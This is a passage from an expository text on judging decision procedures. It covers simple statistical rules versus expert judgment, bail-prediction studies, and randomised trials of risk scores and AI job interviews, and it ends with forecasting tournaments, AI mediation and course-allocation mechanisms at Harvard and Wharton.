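The committee's defeat is less certain than these figures suggest. Only 23 of the students had committee scores on a comparable scale, so the committee's 0.19 is a very rough estimate. The committee had also picked these students, so the test leaves out the applicants it thought worst and can't show how well its scores separated them from stronger ones.

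The same ordering appears in other studies that Dawes and Bernard Corrigan brought together, however. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome.

| Task | Experts (average) | Model of the expert | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, cross-validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
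| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values assigned to ellipses, laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

To make a "model of the expert", a researcher fits a formula to the expert's judgments and then uses it in the expert's place. The formula did better than the expert every time. Formulas with random weights did about as well as these models, provided each weight had the right sign, so the experts' particular weights can't have contributed much to the models' success. This counts against the first explanation, which was that the models extracted a sound policy from the experts' erratic judgments.

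The experts did contribute the list of facts and the direction in which each one pointed. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, coded several features and then rated overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a formula based on the features they had coded did. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it.

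As long as the weights in a formula have the right signs, their exact sizes matter little. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Similarly, in the search example, small departures from the optimal aspiration level made little difference to the result.

Bankers came closest to being an exception. Robert Libby gave 43 loan officers the financial ratios of 60 firms and asked them to pick the 30 that would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time, and models of their judgments were right 72% of the time. Goldberg then rescaled the ratios, some of which had very lopsided distributions, and found that 72% of the models did better than the officers they were based on. Dawes adds that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 48 of the 60 firms correctly, which was better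 than 31 of the 43 officers. But he seems to have chosen that ratio after seeing the results, so its 80% accuracy may be partly due to luck.

Equal weights can also be used when there is no record of outcomes from which to estimate weights. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one, and civil liberties groups objected. Two psychologists, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve and had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the psychologists weighted the three criteria equally. The city adopted the top-scoring bullet, which the experts had rated as more effective at stopping people than the standard one and less likely to injure them or threaten bystanders. Because it rated better on all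 three criteria, people who disagreed about the ideal weights could still prefer it to the standard bullet.

### Why a cruder rule can predict better

Fitted weights predict clearly better than equal weights on only one task in the table, the psychiatric one. That study had 861 patients and 11 scores, or 78 patients per weight. The studies of student grades had 90 students and ten measures, or nine students per weight. Dawes reports that fitted weights may need as many as 15 or 20 cases per weight before they predict new cases better than equal weights.

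Splitting up the error explains why. Suppose the outcome is y = f(x) + e, where f(x) is the average outcome for people with facts x, and e is luck. A rule g, fitted to one sample of past cases, would have come out differently on another sample. Let ḡ(x) be its average prediction over all the samples one might have drawn. Its expected squared error on a new case with facts x is

(f(x) − ḡ(x))² + E[(g(x) − ḡ(x))²] + Var(e).

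The first term is the square of the **bias**, the error that remains after averaging the rule's predictions over samples. The second is the **variance**, the error that comes from the particular sample used. The third is **noise**, which no rule can remove. The cross terms drop out because the rule's deviations from its own average prediction average to zero across samples, and because the noise in the new case is independent of the old sample.

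Suppose an employer predicts job performance from two uncorrelated test scores. Performance is 0.6 times the first score plus 0.4 times the second, plus luck. The scores and the luck are each normally distributed with variance 1. One rule gives both scores a weight of 0.5 without using any data, so it has no variance, and its squared bias averages 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Another rule, which fits both weights to n past employees by least squares, has no bias and a variance of 2/(n − 3).

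| Past employees | Error with equal weights | Error with fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.02 + 0 + 1 = 1.02 | 0 + 0.10 + 1 = 1.10 |
| 103 | 1.02 | 0 + 0.02 + 1 = 1.02 |
| 203 | 1.02 | 0 + 0.01 + 1 = 1.01 |

The equal weights predict better until the employer has 103 records, even though they are wrong. With ten tests and 23 past employees, the variance of the fitted rule would be 10/12, or 0.83, which nearly doubles the error. But equal weights are a bad choice if one test matters far more than the other. If the true weights were 0.9 and 0.1, the squared bias would be 0.32, and the fitted rule would predict better from the tenth employee on.

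### Where simple rules have won

In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared simple decision rules with multiple regression on 20 sets of real data. The task was to predict which of two things scored higher, such as which of two schools had the higher dropout rate. The simplest rules were tallying, which counts the facts in favour of each option, and take-the-best, which goes through the facts in order of reliability and decides on the first one that separates the two. Multiple regression was right 77% of the time on the cases used for fitting, but 68% on new cases. Take-the-best fell from 75% to 71%, and tallying from 73% to 69%.

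A three-point lead over ordinary regression is not much, and statisticians have better methods for small samples. Jan Malte Lichtenberg and Özgür Şimşek therefore compared simple rules, such as equal weighting, with state-of-the-art regression models on 60 data sets in 2016. The simple rules often predicted better, especially when there were few cases to learn from. At least one simple rule did well on nearly every data set, but none did well on all 60, so a reformer would still have to find out which rule suits her data.

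Investment is a harder setting for fitted rules. An investor who wants the best balance of risk and return from 25 assets has to estimate 25 average returns and 325 variances and covariances, all from noisy prices. Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal (2009) compared 14 methods of choosing a portfolio with simply putting an equal share in each asset. Across seven sets of returns, no method was consistently better than equal shares on data not used to fit it. They calculated that the basic optimising method would need about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, before it could be expected to beat equal shares. Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek objected in 2012 that the study had tested optimisers in forms especially sensitive to estimation error, and they described other fairly simple strategies that did beat equal shares.

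Their objection belongs to a more general reply, which is that ignoring data is a crude way of being cautious with it. The employer with 23 records does not have to choose between fitted and equal weights. She can mix them, with a share w for the fitted weights, and her error beyond the noise is then

0.10w² + 0.02(1 − w)².

The excess error is smallest at w = 1/6, at about 0.017, which is less than either rule achieves alone. With 103 records she should mix the rules half and half, which cuts the excess error from 0.02 to 0.01. A Bayesian would describe this as starting with a prior (a belief held before seeing the data) that the weights are probably similar, then updating it with the records. In 2018, Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love proved that tallying and take-the-best are limits of Bayesian inference as the prior becomes infinitely strong. In all their simulations, a prior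 of moderate strength predicted better than either extreme.

The reply seems right about prediction. But the simple rule still has a more limited use, because someone has to choose the strength of the prior, and a county with 23 records and no statistician may choose it badly. If the county now relies on unaided judgment, equal weights may be enough to improve on it.

### Bail and the missing outcomes

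When police in New York City arrest someone, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial or to set conditions, such as bail, that may keep him in jail. The decision is supposed to depend on how likely he is to miss his court date. Judges make this prediction from a file many thousands of times a year, so it looks ideal for the kind of test Meehl reviewed.

But if the judge jails a defendant, nobody finds out whether he would have come to court, which is the problem of selective labels again. Suppose a judge releases young defendants whose families come to the hearing and jails those who arrive alone. Nearly all the ones she releases return. A formula based only on age and criminal record will rate young defendants as safe, recommend releasing all of them, and appear to jail fewer people with no increase in missed court dates.

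Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) partly avoided this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. Within a given courtroom and shift, cases are assigned to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Lenient judges release many defendants whom strict judges would have jailed, and the outcomes of those defendants are on record.

Suppose that out of every 100 defendants, lenient judges release 90, of whom 15 fail to appear, and strict judges release 80, of whom 12 fail to appear. The researcher takes the 90 whom the lenient judges released and uses the formula to choose the ten riskiest, who would be jailed. Because all 90 were in fact released, the researcher knows whether each one appeared. If six of the ten chosen failed to appear, the remaining 80 include nine failures. The formula and the strict judges would then release the same number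 of people from similar groups, with nine failures under the formula and 12 under the strict judges.

This method can test which defendants to jail beyond those the lenient judges jailed, but not whether to release anyone those judges all considered too risky. To simulate a formula that decides every case, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate jailed defendants' outcomes from those of released defendants with similar files. They then checked how far the results depended on these estimates.

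In one such simulation, the formula could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, but every category of offence examined also fell, including violent ones. Judges may have other aims, such as avoiding racial disparities, and in the simulation a formula could achieve the gains while also reducing those disparities.

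### What later work found

A follow-up paper, *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024), examines whether the judges were making mistakes at all. A judge who jails a low-risk defendant may have seen something in court that the file omits, or may weigh the costs differently. The paper shows when both explanations can be ruled out and applies the method to New York.

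Suppose a judge releases defendants of a given age and race whenever she puts their risk below a single threshold. If her predictions are accurate, the people she releases in any risk group must miss court less often, on average, than the people she jails in any other group would have, whatever private information she has. Again, nobody sees what the jailed defendants would have done, but the records of the lenient judges put a limit on how often those defendants would have missed court.

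Suppose a strict judge releases 60 out of 100 defendants in a moderate-risk group, and nine of them fail to appear. Lenient judges release 90 out of 100 similar defendants, and 18 fail to appear. Even if all ten they jail would also have failed to appear, the group contains at most 28 likely failures. The strict judge released nine of these, so at most 19 are among the 40 defendants she jailed, or 47.5%. If she releases people of the same age and race in some higher-risk group, and 55% of them fail to appear, she is jailing safer people than she releases, which no private knowledge can explain.

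In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) study the 25 busiest judges, who heard 243,118 cases. At least 20% of these judges made systematic mistakes. They underreacted to risk, treating defendants with very different files too much alike. A formula did at least as well as those judges across a range of views about how many missed court dates a detention must prevent to be justified.

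This supports the bail study's main claim but narrows it. The 20% is a minimum, since other judges may be making errors that the method cannot detect. But Rambachan's results do not establish that a formula would beat every judge, so the case for replacement is strongest for the judges shown to make errors. The finding also depends on an assumption about what judges care about. If a judge is reluctant to jail married defendants and the records omit marital status, her choices could look like errors of prediction when they reflect her values. Rambachan and Ludwig tried several lists of characteristics that might affect a judge's preferences, and the finding held. They acknowledge that with no restriction on preferences, any pattern of decisions could be called rational.

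Both analyses use the same arrests, from November 2008 to November 2013, so the second improves on the first but adds no new data. New York also changed its bail law substantially in 2019, so the bail system these studies measured no longer exists in the same form.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the near-random assignment of bail judges to estimate the average risk of white and Black defendants, including those in jail. About two-thirds of the gap in release rates between the two groups remained after they accounted for differences in risk. A formula with some racial bias could therefore still be fairer than the judges, though finding out would require measuring its bias in the same way.

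The formula for bail does not have to be complicated either. *Psychological AI* describes a method called select-regress-and-round, which picks a few informative facts, fits their weights and rounds them to small whole numbers that a judge can add in her head. Jongbin Jung and his co-authors devised the method and found that such checklists clearly outperformed judges on past bail cases and did about as well as a machine-learning model with access to every recorded fact. The checklists were also about as accurate as machine learning on 22 other tasks. On this evidence, most of the gain comes from using some consistent rule, as Dawes would have expected.

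### From the file to the courtroom

All these simulations assume that officials do what the formula recommends. Rambachan and Ludwig call their version a thought exercise because, in practice, the judge makes the final decision. Overrides can easily erase a modest gain. In the earlier example, the incumbent is right in 60% of cases and the candidate in 66%. Suppose they disagree in 20 cases out of 100, with the candidate right in 13 and the incumbent in seven. If officials override the candidate in ten of the 20, including eight where it is right, they follow it in five cases where it is right and five where it is wrong, and the six-point gain disappears. Dawes once saw a hospital give up a diagnostic formula because it made obvious errors, although nobody had found a clinician who did better. Only randomised trials and studies after adoption can measure how officials use a formula.

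Past records also come from people who did not know the rule. An applicant who learns that grades count for a third of her score may choose easier courses, and then the same grade no longer predicts the same ability. In the bail case, a defendant cannot change his age or his past arrests, so a formula based on those is harder to game, though police and prosecutors can still change what charges they file.

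Finally, someone has to decide what counts as a good outcome, and the records usually contain only a proxy for it. The decision itself partly causes some recorded outcomes. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects certain diners to tip badly, neglects them and gets the small tip he predicted. Other outcomes are recorded too early, as when an admissions committee cares about what students will have achieved in 20 years but the researcher has only their first-year grades. Dawes answered that distant outcomes are harder for everyone to predict and that no one had given a reason why experts should lose less accuracy than formulas. This is a good answer if the early outcome is only a noisy version of the later one, but not if the two differ systematically, for instance because students with the best first-year grades tend to avoid difficult research.

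Bail records do not distinguish between a defendant who missed court by fleeing the state and one who overslept, and they omit the jobs that defendants lose because they are jailed. The formula can rank defendants by their risk of missing court. A city could use that ranking to cut missed appearances by a quarter or to release two-fifths of the defendants it would otherwise jail. Which it should choose depends on how much harm missed appearances and jailing each cause.

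## Randomised trials of new decision procedures

A county can test the effect of giving judges a risk formula by tossing a coin for each case and showing the judge the formula's score only if the coin lands heads. The two groups of cases will then be alike on average in everything else, including facts nobody recorded. If fewer defendants miss court in one group, either the formula or chance caused the difference, and the county can calculate how large a difference chance alone is likely to produce. The simulations of bail decisions in New York had to assume that officials would follow the formula. In a trial, judges can ignore or misread it, and the results reflect how they actually use it.

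Random assignment also partly solves the problem of selective labels. Suppose 2,000 cases are split at random, and judges decide 1,000 without a risk score and 1,000 with one. Without the score, they release 700 defendants, of whom 560 come to court and 140 don't. With it, they release 750, of whom 600 come and 150 don't. Nobody knows how many of the remaining defendants would have come. But because the split was random, each group contains about the same number of people who would come if released. Judges with the score release 40 more of these people, so about 40 fewer face bail needlessly. The score therefore adds ten missed court dates and prevents about 40 needless bail orders, so judges make about 30 fewer errors, even though their total number of errors remains unknown.

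### Judges with and without a risk score

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) prove in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that this reasoning holds in general, and apply it to their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges there decide soon after an arrest whether to release a defendant on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses the defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks that he will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers gave the judge the scores and the recommendation in randomly selected cases (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020).

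The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests, and judges were given the score in half of them. Their decisions matched the recommendation 76% of the time when they saw it and 70% when they did not. They required cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way. The score did not significantly change their error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes.

This does not rule out a small benefit. If about a fifth of released defendants miss court, the standard error of the difference in error rates is roughly 3 points before any statistical adjustment, so the trial could easily fail to detect a true gain of 2 or 3 points. But the score changed so few decisions that it can't have helped much.

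The trial had no group in which the score alone decided, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated limits on how well it would have done. In the cases where judges did not see the score, they released 195 people for whom it recommended bail and required bail from 89 whom it would have released. The behaviour of the 195 is on record, but how the 89 would have behaved without bail is unknown. The assumption most favourable to the score is that all 89 would have behaved well. Even then, the score would have made more errors than the judges if fewer than 53 of the 195 did wrong, because it would have required bail from the rest needlessly. Only about 5% of defendants in the whole sample committed a violent crime, so on that measure the score almost certainly does worse than the judges.

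In the paper's full calculation, which also uses the other half of the cases and allows for chance, the score alone would lead to substantially more needless bail orders and a significantly higher error rate for violent crime. Someone who cares much more about preventing crime than about needless bail might still want the score to decide, so Ben-Michael and colleagues tried weighting a needless bail order from a hundredth to a hundred times as heavily as a wrongful release. The data did not clearly favour the score at any weight, and for violent crime they favoured the judges once a needless bail order counted for about a third as much as a wrongful release.

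The score's recommendations were harsh, with cash bail in 36% of cases. How harsh they are depends on the cut-offs in the second formula as well as on the predictions. A county could move the cut-offs until the formula recommended cash bail as often as judges require it, which would make the comparison more like the one in the New York simulations. The trial is therefore good evidence against these recommendations but weaker evidence against risk formulas in general. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model now well behind the best ones, and it too was harsher and less accurate than the judges.

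The main weaknesses are that the data cover one county and about 40% of the cases enrolled, and that Ben-Michael and colleagues present the analysis as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final result. Judges may also have learned from the score in some cases and applied what they learned to cases where they did not see it, which would hide part of its effect. The researchers included only first arrests partly to limit such spillovers. But the null result is not unusual. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk assessment, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

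### Job interviews by an AI voice agent

A new process can also replace the people who collect the information and leave the decision to the institution's existing staff. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer-service workers in the Philippines. From March to June 2025, the trial randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to three groups: 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, 40,103 to an interview with an AI voice agent, and the rest to a choice between the two. The agent said at the start of the call that it was an AI, and it used the same list of questions as the recruiters. Afterwards, a human recruiter reviewed each interview and the applicant's scores on a standard test, and decided whether to offer a job.

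The table gives the results for every 10,000 applicants assigned to each kind of interviewer, including those who never completed an interview.

| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 870 | 973 |
| Started the job | 563 | 662 |
| Still employed after a month | 462 | 542 |

The gain in the last row is 80 people, or 17%, with a 95% range of about 38 to 122 people. When asked to predict the results, 48% of the company's recruiters thought retention would be lower with the AI and only 13% thought it would be higher.

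The recruiters do not seem to have simply lowered their standards. They gave AI interviews slightly higher marks than their own, although the applicants' language scores were slightly lower. But if leniency explained all the additional offers, those offers should have gone to weaker applicants. Instead, the 103 additional offers led to 80 more people in work after a month, or 78%, compared with 53% of offers after human interviews. This evidence is tentative because the increases in offers and jobs are small differences between noisy numbers.

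Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gain mainly to better information. The AI covered 6.8 topics on average, compared with 5.5 for the recruiters, who more often ended an interview early because the applicant failed some requirement. AI interviews also took place much sooner. Applicants in this industry often apply to several recruiters at once, so a company that calls first may hire people it would otherwise have lost. The trial measures both effects together, so it can't show how much speed contributed.

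A month is a short time to judge a hire, even in an industry where up to 60% of workers may leave within a year. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a version revised in September 2026, also report that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. However, about 7% of the AI interviews had technical failures, and in another 5% the applicant refused to continue with an AI. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters needed about twice as long to review an AI interview as one of their own. The company in the study had no part in the analysis, which the researchers had registered in advance, but Jabarian became its unpaid chief AI economist after the study.

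When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI, and they had lower test scores on average than those who chose a human. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, a later study with the same company found that offering the choice benefits employers and highly skilled applicants but disadvantages less experienced ones. This may be because the choice itself becomes a signal. A new procedure can thus improve the average result while leaving one group worse off, which an overall comparison would miss.

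AI agents have done worse in other kinds of conversation. Jabarian and Henkel cite 2025 research in which AI agents were less effective than human callers at collecting debts. Debtors have reasons to resist the caller that job applicants don't, so success in one kind of conversation is weak evidence about the other.

### Forecasting tournaments

In the 2010s IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, paid five teams to compete for four years at forecasting the kinds of events intelligence agencies have to assess, such as whether a government will fall or a ceasefire will hold. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* reports a total of 500 questions and more than a million forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won clearly. By its own account, its best forecasts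 were 35% to 72% more accurate than those of the other four teams.

The natural baseline in such a contest is the simple average of everyone's forecasts, which is harder to beat than it looks. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If three people give an event probabilities of 60%, 70% and 80% and it happens, their errors are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04, which average 0.097, while the error of their average forecast, 70%, is 0.09. By this measure, the error of the average forecast is never larger than the forecasters' average error, and the difference equals the variance of their forecasts.

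*Forecasting tournaments* (2014) attributes the project's lead over the simple average to training people to avoid common biases, having them work in teams and prediction markets, moving the best performers into elite teams of "superforecasters", and developing better algorithms for combining forecasts.

An algorithm can improve on the average forecast because averaging doesn't fully use independent evidence. Suppose five people start from even odds, and each has a separate, independent piece of evidence that justifies a forecast of 70%. Multiplying their odds gives the correct combined forecast of (7/3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1, or 98.6%, while the average stays at 70%. If all five instead relied on the same newspaper story, 70% would be right. The best adjustment therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, which the project could estimate from past questions.

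Random assignment supports only some of these explanations. The project randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work in teams or alone, which isolates the effects of training and teamwork. It chose superforecasters for their past accuracy, not at random. Some of them had probably been lucky, so only their results on later questions are a fair test. Those results also combine the effect of talent with the effect of working alongside other talented people.

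It is less clear whether the volunteers beat professional analysts. The project claims that its best forecasts were about 34% more accurate than those of a prediction market in which US intelligence analysts with access to secret information traded. This comparison covered the project's forecasters as a whole, not a separate group of superforecasters, although people often cite it as proof that superforecasters are better than analysts. The analysts also made their forecasts by trading, while the volunteers stated probabilities that the project's algorithms then combined. A good algorithm might have improved the analysts' forecasts just as much, and nobody had assigned people at random to be analysts or volunteers.

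A fair test would collect forecasts from both groups in the same way and combine them with the same algorithm. The existing comparison still supports the narrower claim that the project's whole process, run on volunteers without secret information, was more accurate on these questions than the analysts' market. That may be enough for an agency that is choosing between procedures and only wants better forecasts. It would need to know which part of the process made the difference only if it planned to copy one part without the others.

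The tournament did not test whether officials with better forecasts chose better policies. Its questions were precise, and their answers became known fairly soon, but officials often need to answer vaguer questions, such as whether a treaty will make a region safer.

### Statements for a divided group

When people disagree about what to do, there may be no correct answer to score them against, so Tessler and colleagues (2024) measured agreement in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They trained a language model to act as a mediator. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question, and the model drafted statements meant to express what the group had in common. The members criticised a draft, and the model revised it. Human mediators did the same job for comparison.

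The experiments had 5,734 participants. Tessler and colleagues report that participants preferred the AI's statements to those of the human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided after the AI's mediation, but not after people only shared their opinions with each other.

*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but questions what they mean for democracy, and argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. A simpler problem is that a group can score well on the measure without getting closer to a decision. For example, a group split over raising the retirement age might unanimously endorse a statement that pensions should be both fair and affordable. A group can also converge on a mistake. A better test would let groups make a decision with real consequences, then check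 later whether they still supported it and whether it had worked.

The human mediators were also there only for the experiment and were not an existing institution, so beating them does not show that the AI would beat a professional mediator who can question people in person and meet them again the following week. Language models have improved a lot since 2024, so the result is more useful as an early demonstration than as an estimate of what such a process could now achieve. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that, despite much speculation, researchers have done relatively little to test whether such tools work.

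### Comparing the evidence

| Trial | Did chance decide between the incumbent and the candidate? | Main measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score in Dane County | Yes, for judges with and without the score | Missed court dates and new crimes | No significant change |
| AI interviewer | Yes | Employment after one month | 5.4% of applicants, compared with 4.6% |
| Forecasting tournament | Only among volunteers, not for analysts | Accuracy of forecasts | About 34% better than the analysts' market |
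| AI mediator | No, the human mediators were not an incumbent | Endorsement of statements | Participants preferred the AI's statements |

Only the first two trials compared a candidate procedure with an institution's actual practice. The Dane County trial also came closest to measuring what the decision is meant to achieve, though it measured the harm of needless bail only by the number of people affected. The hiring trial followed applicants into their jobs, and *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, calls the trial's evidence on outcomes unusually direct. But the extra people still employed after a month made up less than 1% of all applicants. The far more impressive-looking 34% in the forecasting tournament comes from a non-randomised comparison.

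The hiring trial is therefore the clearest case here of an imperfect new procedure outperforming an existing one that worked. The AI sometimes crashed and applicants found it less natural to talk to, but more of them ended up in lasting jobs. The trial changed only one step of the hiring process, and experienced staff still made the decision.

### From a trial to full scale

A trial estimates how much better a new procedure did than a particular existing one in a particular place. The same risk score could help a county whose judges are careless and harm one whose judges are careful. Adding more cases from the original county doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how the score would do elsewhere. Suppose the true gain varies between counties with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the only evidence about its average is one very large trial in a single county, which found a gain of 6 points.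 Another county that copies the reform then has about a one-in-five chance of making its decisions worse.

Part of a measured gain may also be taken from people outside the trial. For example, two recruiters might compete for 100 good applicants who all take the first offer they get, and each hire 50. If one starts using an AI that calls applicants sooner, it may hire 60, and a trial inside that company will show a 20% improvement. Once its rival buys the same system, both are back to 50. Any part of the gain in the Philippines that came from speed could shrink as other recruiters adopt AI interviews. Any gain from better matching of people to jobs would remain, because it does not depend on reaching applicants first.

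Expansion can also overload the staff who remain. The AI can hold many interviews at once, but recruiters still have to review them, and Jabarian and Henkel found that the delay moved from arranging interviews to evaluating them. A company that doubled the number of interviews without hiring more reviewers might lose the applicants it had gained, or its reviewers might stop listening carefully to the recordings. A three-month trial is also too short for applicants to learn which answers the AI draws out and recruiters reward, and tell their friends.

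An agency that expands only the reforms with statistically significant trial results should expect many of them to do worse than they did in their trials, even if nothing changes between the trial and full use. Suppose a reform truly improves decisions by 3 points and a trial measures this with a standard error of 3 points. The result is significant only if the trial shows a gain of at least 5.9 points, which happens about one time in six, and the average gain in those trials is 7.5 points. The agency can remove this bias by running a second trial before expanding a reform and using only the second result.

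Assigning whole courts, offices or towns to a procedure, instead of single cases, would address some of the other problems. Each judge would then see the score in every case or in none, so what judges learned from cases with the score could not affect their decisions in cases without it. Assigning whole towns would also capture some of the competition between employers. The trial would have to be much larger, though, because cases from the same court resemble each other, which lowers their effective number just as shared errors do for voters. With 100 cases per court and a correlation of only 0.02 between them, the trial needs about three times as many cases. For Dane County's question, that would mean persuading dozens of courts to accept random assignment of a tool that some judges already want and others distrust.

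## Studies of procedures after adoption

Few institutions would agree to a trial on that scale. Usually a school, a court system or a ministry moves everyone to a new procedure at once, and researchers have to estimate what would have happened under the old one. They compare results before and after the change, look for cases that the change happened to miss, or simulate the alternative from records. This is weaker evidence than random assignment provides, because something else may have changed in the same year. But a study after adoption can follow a procedure for years, as people learn to exploit it or stop paying attention to it.

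### Harvard's course draft

Harvard Business School divides about 9,000 seats in elective courses among some 900 second-year students, who take ten courses each and cannot pay for places. In the mid-1990s it adopted a draft like the ones sports teams use to pick players. Each student submits a ranked list of courses. A computer puts the students in random order and gives each one the highest course on her list that still has a seat. The order reverses in the second round and keeps alternating through the tenth. Students can then swap a course for any that still has room.

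A student can gain by lying about her preferences. Suppose three students need two courses each, and there are four courses, A to D, with two seats each. Ann's order of preference is A, B, C, D, Bob's is B, A, C, D, and Cat's is A, C, D, B. If all three are honest, Ann and Cat fill course A in the first round, so Bob gets B and then C. B is in less demand, so he can safely leave it for the second round. If he lists A first, he gets A and B when the random order puts him among the first two, and B and C otherwise, so he never does worse than by being honest. Ann and Cat now each miss A a third of the time.

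Economists call a procedure **strategy-proof** if nobody can gain by misreporting what they want. They have proved, roughly, that when each person needs several items, such as courses, the only strategy-proof procedures that leave no mutually beneficial swaps to make are dictatorships, in which one student chooses her whole schedule before the next chooses anything. A school can at least draw the order at random. This "random serial dictatorship" was the main theoretical alternative.

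Budish and Cantillon (2010), in *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*, could compare the two procedures because they knew both what students wanted and what students submitted. In May 2005, the school had asked students to name their five favourite courses, two months before they submitted their official lists. Budish and Cantillon simulated each procedure under many random orders for the 456 students who provided both lists.

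| Procedure | Students who get their favourite course | Average rank of the courses received (best possible 5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, if everyone were honest | 83% | 7.76 |
| Draft, as students actually played it | 60% | 8.35 |
| Random serial dictatorship | 47% | 8.94 |

Manipulation did substantial harm. After a typical run of the draft, 84% of students could have made swaps that left everyone involved better off. Even so, the draft outperformed the dictatorship, which nobody can manipulate. The dictatorship gives 29% of students all ten of their favourite courses, compared with 1% under the draft, but it leaves 17% with courses whose average rank is worse than 12, compared with 1% under the draft.

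Budish and Cantillon call the reason "callousness". A lucky student in the dictatorship takes her tenth choice before an unlucky one has had his first, and she gains less from it than he loses. The size of this effect is easy to work out in a simple case, where S students with random tastes each need m courses and there are mS courses with one seat each. In the dictatorship, the student in position k finds (k − 1)m courses gone, so her favourite is still free with probability 1 − (k − 1)/S. The average over all positions is

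1 − (S − 1)/(2S),

or about one half. In the draft, only k − 1 courses are gone when she makes her first pick, and the average is 1 − (S − 1)/(2mS), which is about 95% when m is ten. Harvard's gap was much smaller, since students there wanted many of the same courses and also manipulated their lists.

The impossibility theorem could not settle the choice because it only rules out combinations of properties and does not measure how much students lose when a property is missing. The dictatorship also counts as efficient in the theorem's sense, because a lucky student who has her tenth choice will not give it up for nothing, however much someone else wanted it. A school that required strategy-proofness would have moved from the second row of the table to the third.

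The comparison has two weaknesses. Budish and Cantillon had to fill in each student's ranking below the top five from the list she submitted in July, which probably understates the manipulation. Harvard also never ran the dictatorship, so the results for it are simulated. In the published version, Budish and Cantillon (2012) designed a new draft that reduces the harm from manipulation, so the existing draft was not optimal.

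### Course Match at Wharton

The Wharton School, with about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses a semester, used to assign course seats by auction. Students bid fake money over several rounds. Leftover money had no use, so a student's bids depended as much on her guesses about other bidders as on how much she valued a course, and students reported low satisfaction. *Course Match* (2017), by Budish, Cachon and colleagues, describes the system they built to replace the auction.

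It starts from a four-step theoretical procedure that Budish had proposed. Students report their preferences over schedules. The system gives each student a random budget of tokens, nearly but not exactly equal to everyone else's. A computer then searches for course prices at which demand for each course roughly matches the number of seats. Finally, each student receives the schedule she likes best among those she can afford. Students no longer have to guess what others will bid. In a large school, one student's report hardly moves the prices, so she has little to gain by misreporting.

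The budgets have to differ because equal budgets can make it impossible to ration a seat. If two students with 100 tokens each want the last seat in a course, a price of 100 or less admits both and a higher price admits neither. If one of them has 101 tokens, a price of 100.5 admits only that student.

Even then, prices that match demand to seats exactly may not exist. Budish proved that there are always prices at which the sum of squared enrolment errors across all courses is at most kM/2, where k is the largest number of courses a student may take and M is the number of courses on offer. With k = 8 and M = 300 the limit is 1,200, equivalent to every course being two seats off or 48 courses being five seats off. Wharton could not enrol more students in a course than its room could seat, so Course Match adds two stages that turn the approximate solution into one within the limits on class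 size.

Finding the prices is also hard, and computer scientists believe that no method can reach Budish's bound quickly in every case. Course Match therefore tries many sets of prices, measures how far each set over- or under-fills courses, and uses the result to choose the next set. This search involves solving billions of small optimisation problems. Course Match satisfices in Simon's sense, because it searches for prices that bring the enrolment error down to an acceptable level.

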